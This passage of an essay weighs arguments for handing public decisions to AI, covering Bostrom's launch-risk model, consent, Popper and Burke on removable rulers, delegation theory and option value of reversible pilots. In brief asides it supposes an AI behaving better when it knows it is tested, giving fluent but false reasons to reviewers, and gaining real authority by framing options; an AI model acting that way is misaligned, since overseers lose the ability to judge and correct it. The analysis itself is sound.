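Kulveit's main objection was that even people alive today want more than years of good life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He thought AI could help people understand the world, which most of them do not understand now. He left the desire for the world not to end to a future analysis, which he says he may never write, but that desire matters most here. A person who dies of heart disease usually leaves behind children, friends and unfinished work that others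 can take up, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Anyone who cares about that difference should give *L* a value above zero.

Bostrom writes in a footnote to the paper that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader pointed out that the model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies exactly like the certain death of 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Few people would approve of the second bargain, and the reader thought the first was worse, since the survivors of the second could at least rebuild. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to outcomes in which a few live and most die. Both are good reasons to treat the bargains differently, but a calculation of average life expectancy includes neither,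 so we cannot use it to determine which bargains are permissible.

The surgery analogy also assumes that there is no other treatment. A reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in detail but never estimates how likely people are to achieve long lives without superintelligence. If there were a 20% chance that ordinary medicine would give the living 1,400 years, the baseline would be 312 years instead of 40, and the limit in the now-or-never model would fall from 97% to 78%. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would be a reason to wait longer. He wrote that the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation. But he considers longevity research slow so far and doubts that many people would choose preservation. He has offered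 only brief impressions like these to defend the premise that no better course is available.

### Consent

Surgeons ask for the patient's consent even when the odds are good. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, and the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that this omission "suggests a shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI.

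He had set out the ethical problem in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). The paper opens with a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to rise for a ship, and the driver asks whether to try to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

Bostrom could also decline the jump, because saving five minutes does not justify a 1% risk of death. Someone with 40 years left should not accept a risk above about one in four million to gain five minutes. The need for consent is clearer if we suppose that one passenger will die without reaching a hospital, and that the jump would increase the group's total expected years of life. The other passengers could still reasonably insist that the driver ask them before risking their lives.

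Häggström insists on informed consent for superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, which even he might find excessive. But he thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take "the most momentous action ever in the history of humanity". He doubts that they would get it. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, although a survey could test it.

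An advocate of an early launch might say that people are confused about what they want and would choose the longer life if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, and although he doesn't reject all paternalism, he rejects a kind that offers people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He also objects that Bostrom's paper limits its claims in a way that lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström wants him to take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later, and he fears what policymakers, including Dario Amodei, will do with it.

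Bostrom came closest to an answer in his exchange with Kulveit. He wrote that the patient makes the final decision, but somebody may still analyse the odds to inform it, and that the analysis does not depend on who ought to decide. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle a company or a government to act on the result.

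Majority consent would let 60% of people stake the lives of the other 40%, who could not opt out. It would also let a young and healthy majority vote to wait while older people who would have accepted the risk died. Voting against a launch does have the advantage that people can vote again when the research has improved, which they cannot do if a launch kills them. But that second vote will come too late for anyone who dies in the meantime.

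## The case for keeping a bad system that can correct itself

Some political thinkers value a government most for its error correction, meaning the ways it finds, admits and repairs its mistakes, including the removal of bad rulers. Elections serve this purpose because people who can vote again can change their minds. These thinkers judge a political system more by how well it limits and repairs bad rule than by the quality of its average decision. On this view, a government that often blunders may be worth keeping, and people may have good reason to refuse a wiser one that they could never dismiss. Locke's argument about lions belongs to this tradition. Edmund Burke later defended existing institutions on the grounds that reformers know too little, and Karl Popper defended democracy on the grounds that people need a way to get rid of bad rulers.

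### Burke on what reformers cannot see

Burke, a member of the British Parliament, attacked the French revolutionaries in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) for rebuilding a whole state from theory. He thought of government as an experimental science that nobody lives long enough to master. He argued that a measure may do harm at first and still turn out well, that an attractive scheme may end shamefully, and that a country's prosperity may depend on some arrangement that looks trivial. Burke therefore asked for "infinite caution" from anyone about to pull down a structure that had served society tolerably for ages. He thought each person's stock of reason was small, so people did better to draw on the accumulated experience of nations.

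Suppose a finance ministry requires two officials to sign every payment. The rule causes visible delays, but nobody can count the frauds it deters. A reformer who looks only at the delays will set the baseline too low, and may discover the mistake only after abolishing the rule.

Burke's argument is harder to use against an AI system than against a French revolutionary, because a model trained on centuries of history and law does not rely on one person's stock of reason. But the model learns from what people recorded, and Burke was worried about causes that nobody had noticed. A bigger difficulty is that his argument protects only institutions that have worked tolerably, so it does not readily answer someone who finds the present ones intolerable. Institutions can also last for centuries, as slavery did, because they serve the people powerful enough to keep them.

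### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. In *The Open Society And Its Enemies* (1945), he pointed out that the question almost forces people to reply "the best" or "the wisest", since nobody recommends rule by the greatest fool. He thought it wiser to expect bad rulers and ask how institutions can stop them from doing too much damage. In *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist, he narrowed the question to how a state can be set up so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed.

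Popper used "democracy" for a government that people can dismiss peacefully, for example through elections, and "tyranny" for one they can remove only by a successful revolution, which usually means they can't remove it. He did not claim that majorities are usually right, or that democracies adopt better policies than a benevolent tyrant would. Bartlett's comparison of the abilities of human and machine rulers still addresses Plato's question of who should rule.

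A simple model shows what removal can be worth. Suppose that a good government turns bad with probability *d* in any year, and that people replace a bad government with a good one with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of years with bad government is

*d* / (*d* + *r*).

A clumsy democracy with a 5% chance each year of turning bad (*d*) and a 20% chance each year of recovering (*r*) has bad government one year in five in the long run. A ruler whom nobody can remove may be five times as reliable, with *d* at 1%, but has an *r* of zero. For the first 22 years, the chance that this ruler has gone bad is below the democracy's long-run 20%. After a century it is 63%, and it eventually approaches 100% however small *d* is, as long as *d* is above zero.

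These numbers are invented, and an advocate of AI rule could reply with a smaller *d*. At 0.1% a year, the ruler would take 223 years to reach the democracy's 20%, and few people plan that far ahead. But it would take about 3,000 years of good rule to show that the risk is that low, by the standard used earlier for trials without a disaster.

Popper's preference went further than this model can support. He would rather accept a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people could work peacefully to change it, than submit to any tyranny, however wise. In his 1988 article, he argues that even a benevolent dictator takes away everyone else's responsibility, a reason that does not depend on rates of failure. People who would willingly give up some responsibility for better hospitals may not find this decisive.

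### Rule by the knowledgeable

Voters have to notice bad government before they can remove it, and Jason Brennan doubts that they know enough to do so. In *The Power of the Multitude* (2018), Bagg quotes Brennan's description of typical electorates as "ignorant, irrational, misinformed nationalists". Brennan proposes giving more political power to people who know more, which philosophers call epistocracy. A state might require voters to pass a test, as drivers must, or give some citizens extra votes. He admits that democracies had the best record of the twentieth century, but argues that their flaws are serious enough to oblige us to try something else.

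Some democrats answer that crowds can be wise even if their members aren't, and their best-known support is Condorcet's jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Bagg, a political theorist, is unconvinced because voters influence one another and somebody has to decide which options they choose between. If the theorem did apply to real elections, they would almost never go wrong.

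Bagg therefore grants most of what critics say about voters, but defends democracy because it makes it harder for a faction to capture the state and use its power for the faction's own ends at other people's expense. Elections, universal suffrage and a state strong enough to act all help prevent capture. Incumbents in a democracy also try to entrench themselves, but they may lose the next election, and their opponents could then use the same tricks against them. An organised opposition resists them in the meantime, and some officials, lawyers and journalists believe in the rules for their own sake.

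Bagg compares this with the political meritocracy that Daniel Bell defends, in which the top leaders do not face competitive elections. Political merit is a vague standard, so those in charge can promote allies and call them the best candidates. Bagg cites evidence that Xi Jinping used an anti-corruption campaign to do this before China ended presidential term limits in 2018. Bell would add independent checks on the leaders, but concedes the checks would last only as long as the leaders respected them. He hopes moral education would make them do so.

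A test for voters would give incumbents a similar opportunity. Brennan speculates that American Democrats would want either a very low or a very high educational requirement, while Republicans would want one in the middle, such as a high-school diploma. A party with a brief majority could choose the requirement that suited it, win the next election with the smaller electorate, and then adjust the requirement again. Gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries to favour one party, is more limited because every voter still has to be placed in some district, whereas a party that controlled the test could keep changing who was allowed to vote.

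Bagg also doubts that the test would do much good. Voters choose between parties rather than policies, and people with more information are often just better at defending what they already believe. Members of disadvantaged groups may vote for a party because people like them do, but their votes still give politicians a reason not to ignore them.

His argument about who would write the test is convincing. His refusal to allow any experiment is less convincing, because a town could try a voter test for one council term, under a law that expired automatically, without much danger to the country. Rulers can also be both competent and removable. Landa and Pevnick (2019) defend representative democracy as a special kind of epistocracy, since well-designed institutions can produce unusually competent policymakers.

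### The same reply to AI rule

Most of Bagg's argument about the voter test also applies to training an AI ruler. Somebody chooses the system's goals, its training data and when to update it. These choices are at least as open to dispute as political merit, and harder for outsiders to follow. If the people who approve each version can also shape its values, they can build one that favours their own position and then approve its successor. Bagg makes a narrower version of this point in response to Brennan, who suggests giving extra weight to the votes of people from underrepresented groups who pass the test. Bagg replies that complex algorithms for deciding elections only increase the opportunity and the incentive to manipulate them.

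Limiting the government's powers would not be enough to prevent this. Bagg argues that private groups can grow strong enough to capture even a state with narrow powers. This is a particular concern if a private company maintains the ruler.

Popper thought that no tyrant's power could be absolute as long as no one could physically dominate everyone else, because even the worst tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen, and must make concessions to them. An AI system that ran the police and the ministries could do without many of these helpers, and so could a person who controlled it.

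An AI ruler might also make mistakes even if nobody has captured it. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, describes differences in how people think as a distributed way of detecting errors. In the same public controversy, one person notices a safety risk, another a threat to civil rights, and others an economic opportunity or a failing institution. Takahashi wants AI to help such people understand one another, and warns against letting any single way of reasoning become so complete that people stop noticing the errors it misses. The paper is a theoretical proposal, but it points to a weakness in Bartlett's network of driverless cars. A network that copies every lesson to every car will copy a mistaken lesson just as quickly, leaving no car that learned something different.

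Correcting an error requires acting on it as well as detecting it, and people in democracies often see a disaster coming but cannot persuade anyone to act. Popper's test also allows an AI system to hold office if voters could actually dismiss it at the next election, since he cares more about whether people can remove a ruler than about who or what the ruler is.

### The charge of favouring whatever exists

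Both defenders and critics of a flawed system can use an argument that the economist Harold Demsetz made in 1969. *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (Conversable Economist, 2021) quotes his complaint that economists compared existing institutions with an ideal, found a gap, and concluded that the institutions were inefficient. He called this the nirvana approach, and wanted economists to compare real arrangements with each other instead.

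Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-profit body should therefore pay for it. Demsetz replied that studying only private firms could not show whether government would do better. *The Nirvana Approach* (Fraser Institute, 2023) compares the mistake to that of a skating judge who watches the first contestant and gives the prize to the second without seeing them skate. Similarly, a list of the failures of human government, however long, does not show that another system would govern better.

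But defenders of democracy can make the same mistake by comparing a real AI system with a textbook democracy in which voters notice every failure and punish the right people. Bagg reports research showing that voters sometimes punish leaders for things no leader could control. In the model above, that makes *r* smaller and *d* larger. Demsetz would want estimates of both from actual elections and would not treat every uncorrected error as a fault. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than it is worth, and some mistakes in government are likewise not worth correcting.

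*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) offers a way to check for status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. It describes a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the group with reliable service chose what they already had, and so did 58% of the other group. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

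The reversal test works as follows:

1. Take a quantity that somebody proposes to change, and suppose that critics think the change would make things worse.
2. Ask the critics about a change in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would be worse too, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts are, so the critics owe an explanation.
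4. If they have none, we should suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. People who think it would be bad to raise intelligence safely rarely want to lower it, so they must explain why the current level happens to be the right one. We can fairly ask for the same kind of explanation from someone who opposes letting machines make any more public decisions but would not take back the ones they already make.

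Bostrom and Ord discuss several answers. One is that evolution has already produced the best value, which resembles Burke's trust in old institutions. They reply that conditions change, that the best option may never have arisen, and that evolution selects for reproduction rather than for good lives. The same doubts apply to institutions, since some may survive because they are good at protecting rulers. Another answer is that changing over would cost too much, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system. A third is risk. Bostrom and Ord point out that uncertainty alone is no reason to keep things as they are, because the results may also be better than anyone expects. It becomes a reason only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains, which brings us back to the break-even formula.

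Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test to take account of these answers. In the test, poison enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain, so people take a treatment that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Years later the poison begins to disappear. Nobody would add more poison to stop people from becoming cleverer, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison.

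Suppose an epidemic leaves a country short of judges for several years, and its courts let an AI system decide small claims. If people want to keep the system after the judges return, that is a good reason to think it would have been worth adopting even without the shortage. But these people have seen the results and can still stop using it. After an irreversible handover, nobody could choose whether to keep the system.

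The test is also less useful against someone who opposes a complete handover. It works best for small changes to something that varies by degrees, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it gives a less definite verdict on large ones. An opponent of a complete handover can reasonably believe that the best amount of machine authority lies between none and all. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that critics can meet its demand in a way they missed. A follower of Popper who wants bad rulers to be easier to remove than they are now would pass it easily, because that person is not defending the status quo.

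In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman found that opponents of reform had relied on three arguments for two centuries: the reform will produce the opposite of what it intends (perversity), it will change nothing (futility), or it will endanger something valuable that already exists (jeopardy). Burke's warning that attractive schemes can end shamefully is an argument from perversity. Bagg argues from futility when he doubts that a test would improve voting, and from jeopardy when he warns that it would endanger competitive elections. This is awkward for Bagg, because earlier writers used all three arguments against extending the vote.

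An old argument can still be correct, and Bagg explains step by step how a party could exploit a voter test. Hirschman also found that reformers have stock arguments of their own, including that inaction will lead to disaster and that history is already moving in their direction. Gawdat uses both when he predicts years of dystopia under human control and adds that leaders will have to hand over power anyway.

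### When the means of correction have gone

The case for keeping a bad system depends on its ability to improve, so it weakens when a government rigs elections, controls the courts and silences its critics. Burke and Popper both accepted this to some degree. Burke wrote that a state with no way of changing has no way of preserving itself, although he thought only overwhelming necessity could excuse a resort to anarchy. He wanted people to change the faulty part and keep the rest. In *Edmund Burke on the Necessity of a Malleable Government*, an extract from the *Reflections*, he praises the English for doing so both times they found themselves without a king in the seventeenth century.

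Popper was more willing to see a government fall. Where people cannot remove their rulers peacefully, he thought reasonable reform required a violent overthrow followed by the introduction of democracy. The second step matters because people who have lost the power to dismiss their rulers have a strong reason to regain it, and handing power to an AI system that nobody can dismiss would not restore it.

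Most failing systems are somewhere in between. Bagg admits that elites have already substantially captured many democracies, and he recommends redistributing economic power and letting randomly chosen citizens oversee officials. In the model, if capture reduces *r* from 20% to 5%, the democracy has bad government half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The irremovable ruler with a 1% yearly chance of going bad now takes 69 years, rather than 22, to become as likely to be bad as the democracy. Someone aged 60 might find that attractive, but a newborn would probably live to see the ruler become the worse choice.

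The conservative case is weakest for people who already live under a dictator and have no realistic way to restore elections. They would exchange one ruler they cannot vote out for another, so Popper's distinction gives them little reason to refuse. But they would still lose the chance that human weaknesses will bring their ruler down.

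## The case for limited delegation that can be withdrawn

Someone can accept Popper's demand that rulers be removable and still think that present governments are bad enough to justify trying something else. On this middle view, a poor baseline is a reason to give an AI system authority over a limited set of decisions, as long as people keep the power to take it back.

### How much to hand over

People often delegate to someone who does not fully share their interests. An investor may use an adviser whose fees she would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than she does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines when the same reasoning justifies delegating to an AI system. The answer depends on the system's accuracy (how close its beliefs are to the truth), its value alignment (how closely its aims match the delegator's)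 and its reach (the range of options and problems open to it, which may be much wider than a human's).

Universal delegation is the willingness to let an agent decide any problem, while context-specific delegation covers only a defined class of problems. Universal delegation is very demanding even when Alice, who delegates, and the agent want exactly the same things. Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that Alice should be willing to delegate every problem only if she totally trusts the agent's expectations. If she learns that the agent expects a policy to create at least 1,000 jobs, she must expect at least 1,000 too. The same must hold for every other quantity, so she cannot think that the agent is even a little too optimistic about anything.

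Herrmann and colleagues then let Alice's values differ from the agent's, and prove that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose Alice learned exactly what the agent believes and wants. If she would still prefer one action where the agent prefers another, there is at least one decision she should keep for herself. For example, in a drought she might want to send water to the towns when the agent would send it to the farms. If the agent has to choose between exactly those two plans, it will choose the one she thinks worse. The proof also covers cases where Alice doesn't know what the agent wants, by constructing two plans that differ only if the agent has the aims she disagrees with. Universal delegation would let the agent choose between those two plans, so a single disagreement is enough to rule it out.

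Human ignorance makes part of this condition easier to meet. If Alice knows almost nothing about water supply, she may adopt the agent's forecasts once she hears them. Her own decisions will also be worse, which lowers the baseline that a limited delegation has to beat. But ignorance cannot close a gap between her values and the agent's, because she can know little about droughts and still care just as much about the towns. It may also make such a gap harder for her to notice.

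The theorem shows that Alice would do better to hold some decisions back if she can, not that a complete handover is worse than none. A society that had to hand over everything or nothing would compare how well each option does on average, and could reasonably accept an agent that it knew would get some decisions wrong. The theorem therefore counts against a complete handover only where a partial one is available. Herrmann and colleagues also assume that Alice and the agent both maximise expected utility. They concede that real AI systems often do not, but argue that this makes broad delegation harder to justify, since Alice would know even less about such a system's preferences.

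Context-specific delegation can be rational even with a badly aligned agent, as one of the paper's examples shows. Alice finds a box that holds one of several equally likely sums, some of them negative. She can open it or leave it shut and get nothing. Of the three boxes she might face, one is worth 2 on average, another breaks even, and the third would lose money on average, so she leaves that one shut. Her average winnings are 0.67. Bob has the same beliefs and makes the same choices, but he can also reach two boxes worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face any of the five, he wins 1.90 on average. Alice would rather he didn't keep any of it, but she would still gain by delegating if he kept a fee of 1.2.

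Herrmann and colleagues go further, arguing that even an agent that tried to minimise Alice's winnings would be worth using if the worst option open to it were better than the best one open to her. This is the "little to lose" form of the low-baseline argument, and it works only because the agent cannot reach worse options. Suppose Bob could also reach a sixth box, with a guaranteed loss of 5.5, and would open it for reasons of his own. That would cancel everything Alice gains from him, even without a fee. The harm a system can do depends on its powers as well as its aims, and people can usually check its powers more easily than its aims.

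The cost of delegating also includes the cost of supervision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that people should match the degree of oversight to the task and adjust it as the task changes. For high-consequence work, monitoring an AI system closely enough may cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

### Rules for experts who know more than their overseers

Legislatures already delegate to bodies that know more than they do. A government agency may understand drug safety or aviation far better than the politicians who created it or the judges who review it, but it may also drift from its purpose or fall under the influence of the industry it regulates. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law for ways to manage the same combination of expertise and unreliable aims in AI. The paper is about using AI to regulate AI, but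 most of its conditions for delegation would also suit other public decisions.

Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need to stay with humans or under their close direction. Under similar rules, a city could let an AI system schedule public housing repairs and tell it to schedule the most dangerous homes first within a fixed budget, while the council kept any decision to demolish a building.

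Other conditions concern procedure. Judges often cannot tell whether a technical decision was correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the whole record of evidence and gave reasons. These must be the reasons it acted on, not a plausible justification made up afterwards. Agencies must also give notice of a proposed rule and let the people it affects comment. This makes the rule more legitimate and brings in knowledge the experts lack. For instance, a tenant may know that the broken lift on the repair list is the only way out for a neighbour in a wheelchair.

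The demand that decision-makers give their true reasons is the hardest to apply to AI. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check a model's stated reasons by examining its internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, and he thinks this could give a better guarantee than we get from human officials. If those methods fall short, a fluent system could satisfy a reviewer without revealing why it made its decision. Broughel's warning about agencies that use AI to produce more impressive justifications would then apply to the AI itself.

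In one of Caputo's applications, an AI works out when a company's systems need comprehensive safety evaluations, and an accountable human may accept or reject the threshold it proposes. Strictly speaking, this is advice rather than delegation, but advice can carry a great deal of power. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to make a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers still sign the decisions, because they cannot choose an option they never hear about. Limits on an AI system's authority therefore need to cover who draws up the options as well as who approves them.

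Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and the law he borrows from is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes that empower them, because it thought deference left agencies too much autonomy. But Congress can still withdraw power from an agency that goes badly wrong by amending or repealing those statutes.

### What a way back is worth

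Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open by studying decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the idea separately. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it as a choice between preserving and developing a tract of land in each of two periods. People cannot restore the land once they develop it, but if they preserve it in the first period, they can still develop it in the second, when they know more about the benefits.

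Option value is what people gain by choosing after they have learned more, instead of settling now on whatever looks best on average. It is never negative, because people who learn nothing useful can still do what they would have done anyway. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it does require new information and the freedom to act on it. Fisher says that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have left it out by replacing uncertain future benefits with their average.

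Suppose a new system of government is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 per period, and people learn which after living under it for one period. The present system is worth 20 per period, or 40 over two. If people must adopt the new system for good, it averages 10 per period, or 20 over two, so they should refuse. If they can go back, they average 10 in the first period. In the second, they keep the new system if it is worth 60 and otherwise return to the present one, which averages 40. The total is 50, so they should accept. Trying the new system on a tenth of the country first is better still. It lowers the average for the first period only from 20 to 19, and people learn just as much, so the total is 59.

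The table repeats the calculation for two worse baselines.

| Choice | Baseline of 20 per period | Baseline of 0 | Baseline of −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 40 | 0 | −60 |
| Adopt the new one for good | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Adopt it everywhere, with a way back | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Try it on a tenth of the country, with a way back | 59 | 31 | −11 |

The value of being able to return to the old system is the chance that the new one fails multiplied by what people would gain by going back. If the baseline is 20, the chance of failure is one half and the gain is 60 points, so a government should be willing to give up as much as 30 points to keep its old offices in working order. The option is worth only five points when the baseline is −30, because the old system is then almost as bad as the failed new one.

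A low baseline also favours a larger trial. The new system averages 10 in its first period, so the trial should expose as few people as possible if the present system gives them more than that. If the present system gives them less, a small pilot leaves most of the country under the worse system for another period. At a baseline of −30, even adopting the new system permanently is better than the pilot.

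Advocates of a rapid handover could fairly cite that last result, but it depends on the short horizon. Over 50 periods, the pilot is worth 709 and permanent adoption 500, because people who permanently adopted a bad system would have to live with it for another 49 periods. If neither a trial nor a return were possible, permanent adoption would still be far better than making no change, which is worth −1,500.

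The case for the pilot also depends on failure being only moderately bad. If failure is worth −1,000 per period instead of −40, and the baseline stays at −30, permanent adoption is worth −940 over two periods, compared with −60 for doing nothing. The pilot on a tenth of the country is worth −59, barely better than doing nothing, while a pilot on a hundredth is worth −19. Badly governed people who face such a risk still have good reason to experiment, but only on a very small scale.

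### Which replacement to try first

Being able to go back also changes which replacement people should try. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes an organisation looking for a cheaper way to make something. Researching a process called alpha costs 15 and takes one period, after which alpha will save either 100 or 55, with equal chance. Researching another process, omega, costs 20 and takes two periods, with a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and researching omega alone is worth 19.7.

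The organisation should start with omega, even though alpha looks far better by ordinary standards. Alpha is cheaper and quicker, and its payoff has a higher average and less variance. But if omega succeeds, the organisation doesn't need alpha, and if omega fails, alpha is still available. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, only slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

Weitzman states his general rule for Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes with unknown rewards. She gives each box a reservation price, the certain reward at which she would be indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. By his formula, omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. She opens the box with the highest reservation price first and stops once she finds a reward larger than the reservation price of every box still closed. Outcomes below a box's reservation price don't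 affect that price, however bad they are, because Pandora can always keep something better.

The present system of government corresponds to Pandora's fallback, the reward she has before she opens any box. A poor fallback makes more boxes worth opening, and to that extent the low-baseline argument is sound. But the fallback does not affect the order in which she should open them. Bad government is therefore as much a reason to try Bagg's panels of randomly chosen citizens as to try AI, and anyone who wants to start with AI has to show that it has more to offer than the panels.

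Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, found the reverse of Weitzman's result for irreversible commitments. An investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that later news will show the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news doesn't affect the timing, because an investor who waits can still act on it. An investor should therefore sometimes delay a project with a very high expected return while going ahead with one whose expected return is small. A low baseline makes delay more harmful and the mistake smaller, so badly governed people could also commit sooner under Bernanke's rule.

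These results mean that a system that could perform brilliantly or disastrously may be well worth trying even if adopting it permanently would be a terrible choice. Adopting it without a trial is like taking a box without opening it, an option that *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) adds to Weitzman's model. The searcher saves the effort of inspecting the box but may find the contents worse than she expected.

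People have to live under a government while they test it, unlike Pandora with her boxes, so any harm they suffer during the trial must be subtracted from the value of searching. Some trials might also end the search. Weitzman notes that his equations can allow for a catastrophic accident that destroys every reward, including the fallback. In the two-period example with a baseline of 20, the pilot is worth 59 without a catastrophe, and staying put is worth 40. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the pilot is worth running as long as the chance of one is below 32%. If it counts as −1,000, the limit is 1.8%. Both limits come from the break-even formula, with a successful pilot in place of a successful handover. A pilot meets the break-even condition more easily than a handover only if its failures stay within the pilot.

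### Learning from a trial

The example assumes a pilot on a tenth of the country always gives the right verdict. If the pilot is right only four times in five, it is worth 49 instead of 59, slightly less than a full trial that settles the matter. Below 62% accuracy, it is not worth running. A small trial can mislead because its engineers give it more attention than a national system would get, or because an AI system behaves better when it can tell it is being tested.

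How fast to adopt a new technology depends on how people learn about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about the risks of technologies like generative AI over time. In the model, society should adopt them gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) responds that people may learn about harms only by using the technology. If so, they learn nothing by waiting, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside the real world.

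Gans has a good point about government, since laboratory tests won't show how well an AI system runs a welfare office. This supports early trials, but it supports large ones only when small ones would teach us much less, or when the baseline is so low that including more people would benefit them.

Roland (2001), in *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics*, gives a deliberately simplified account of the "Washington consensus" that dominated advice to former communist countries in the early 1990s. Its supporters reasoned that these economies began from a deeply inefficient position and that economic theory promised sure gains, so they wanted governments to push reforms through while they had the chance and make them irreversible. Supporters of the rival view, which Roland prefers, thought that reform might turn out very well or very badly, and wanted experiments that governments could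 abandon.

If the gains are certain, the option to go back has no value, and removing that option stops opponents from undoing a good reform. The two-period example can include such opponents. With a baseline of 0, permanent adoption is better than reversible adoption if opponents would throw out a successful system more than two-thirds of the time. With a baseline of 20, permanent adoption is not better even if they would always throw it out.

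A government can also protect a reform by building support for it. *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) uses a model of the transition in Eastern Europe to show that gradual reforms may be easier to start, and that each step should build support for the next. Roland explains that a government should begin with the reforms most likely to please voters. If these go well but cannot last without later ones, voters will accept harder measures to keep their gains.

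Starting with the tasks most likely to please people makes sense for a government that already knows AI should hold power. It is a poor way to find out whether AI should, because those tasks are seldom the ones where failure would be worst. Success at answering tax questions is weak evidence of how a system would sentence criminals. A government that is still unsure would do better to try a few difficult cases early, with a judge ready to overrule the result.

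Moving gradually can itself also make a change harder to undo. Dewatripont and Roland suggest in an earlier version of their paper that gradual reform may become harder to reverse because it encourages so much investment. An AI system could likewise become harder to withdraw as contractors, officials and the public come to rely on it, even if the law still allows the government to switch it off. Each new task may look like a small trial that is easy to end, while the system as a whole becomes harder to give up.

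## How bad the status quo is, and what to compare AI with

A government that tries out an AI system may give it too much credit if it compares the results with how things were just before the trial. Governments tend to try drastic remedies when things are unusually bad, and unusually bad periods often end without any remedy.

### Replacing a system at its worst

After a terrible year, a government's results tend to move back towards the average even if nobody does anything, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Results depend partly on lasting causes, such as the quality of the civil service, and partly on luck, such as harvests and oil prices. A terrible year usually involves bad luck, which probably won't be as bad the next year.

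Suppose a government scores 50 in an average year, and any gap from 50 typically halves within a year. If its score drops to 30, we should expect about 40 the next year and 45 the year after. If people replace it at 30 and the new system then scores 40, they will credit the new system with the ten-point gain, although the old one would probably have done just as well.

The same mistake makes people accept too much risk. If a successful replacement is worth 60 and disaster −1,000, someone who uses the bad year's value of 30 as the baseline will accept up to a 2.8% chance of disaster. The right baseline for a permanent handover is close to the long-run average of 50, which lowers the limit to 0.9%.

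Football is a good place to look for this effect, because clubs often sack managers after a run of defeats and results come out every week. In a study published in 2011, the economist Bas ter Weel examined the top Dutch league from 1986 to 2004. He looked at 184 changes of manager, 81 of them forced, at 19 clubs, according to Soccermetrics' *Effect of manager turnover on team performance*. He measured a team's form by its average points over four matches, and compared clubs that sacked their manager after a slump with clubs that kept theirs. The second group covered 212 slumps in which results had fallen below 75% of the season's average.

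Results improved after a sacking, but they also improved at the clubs that kept their managers. Any benefit from a new manager lasted one match. New managers with more experience or better playing careers did no better than the rest.

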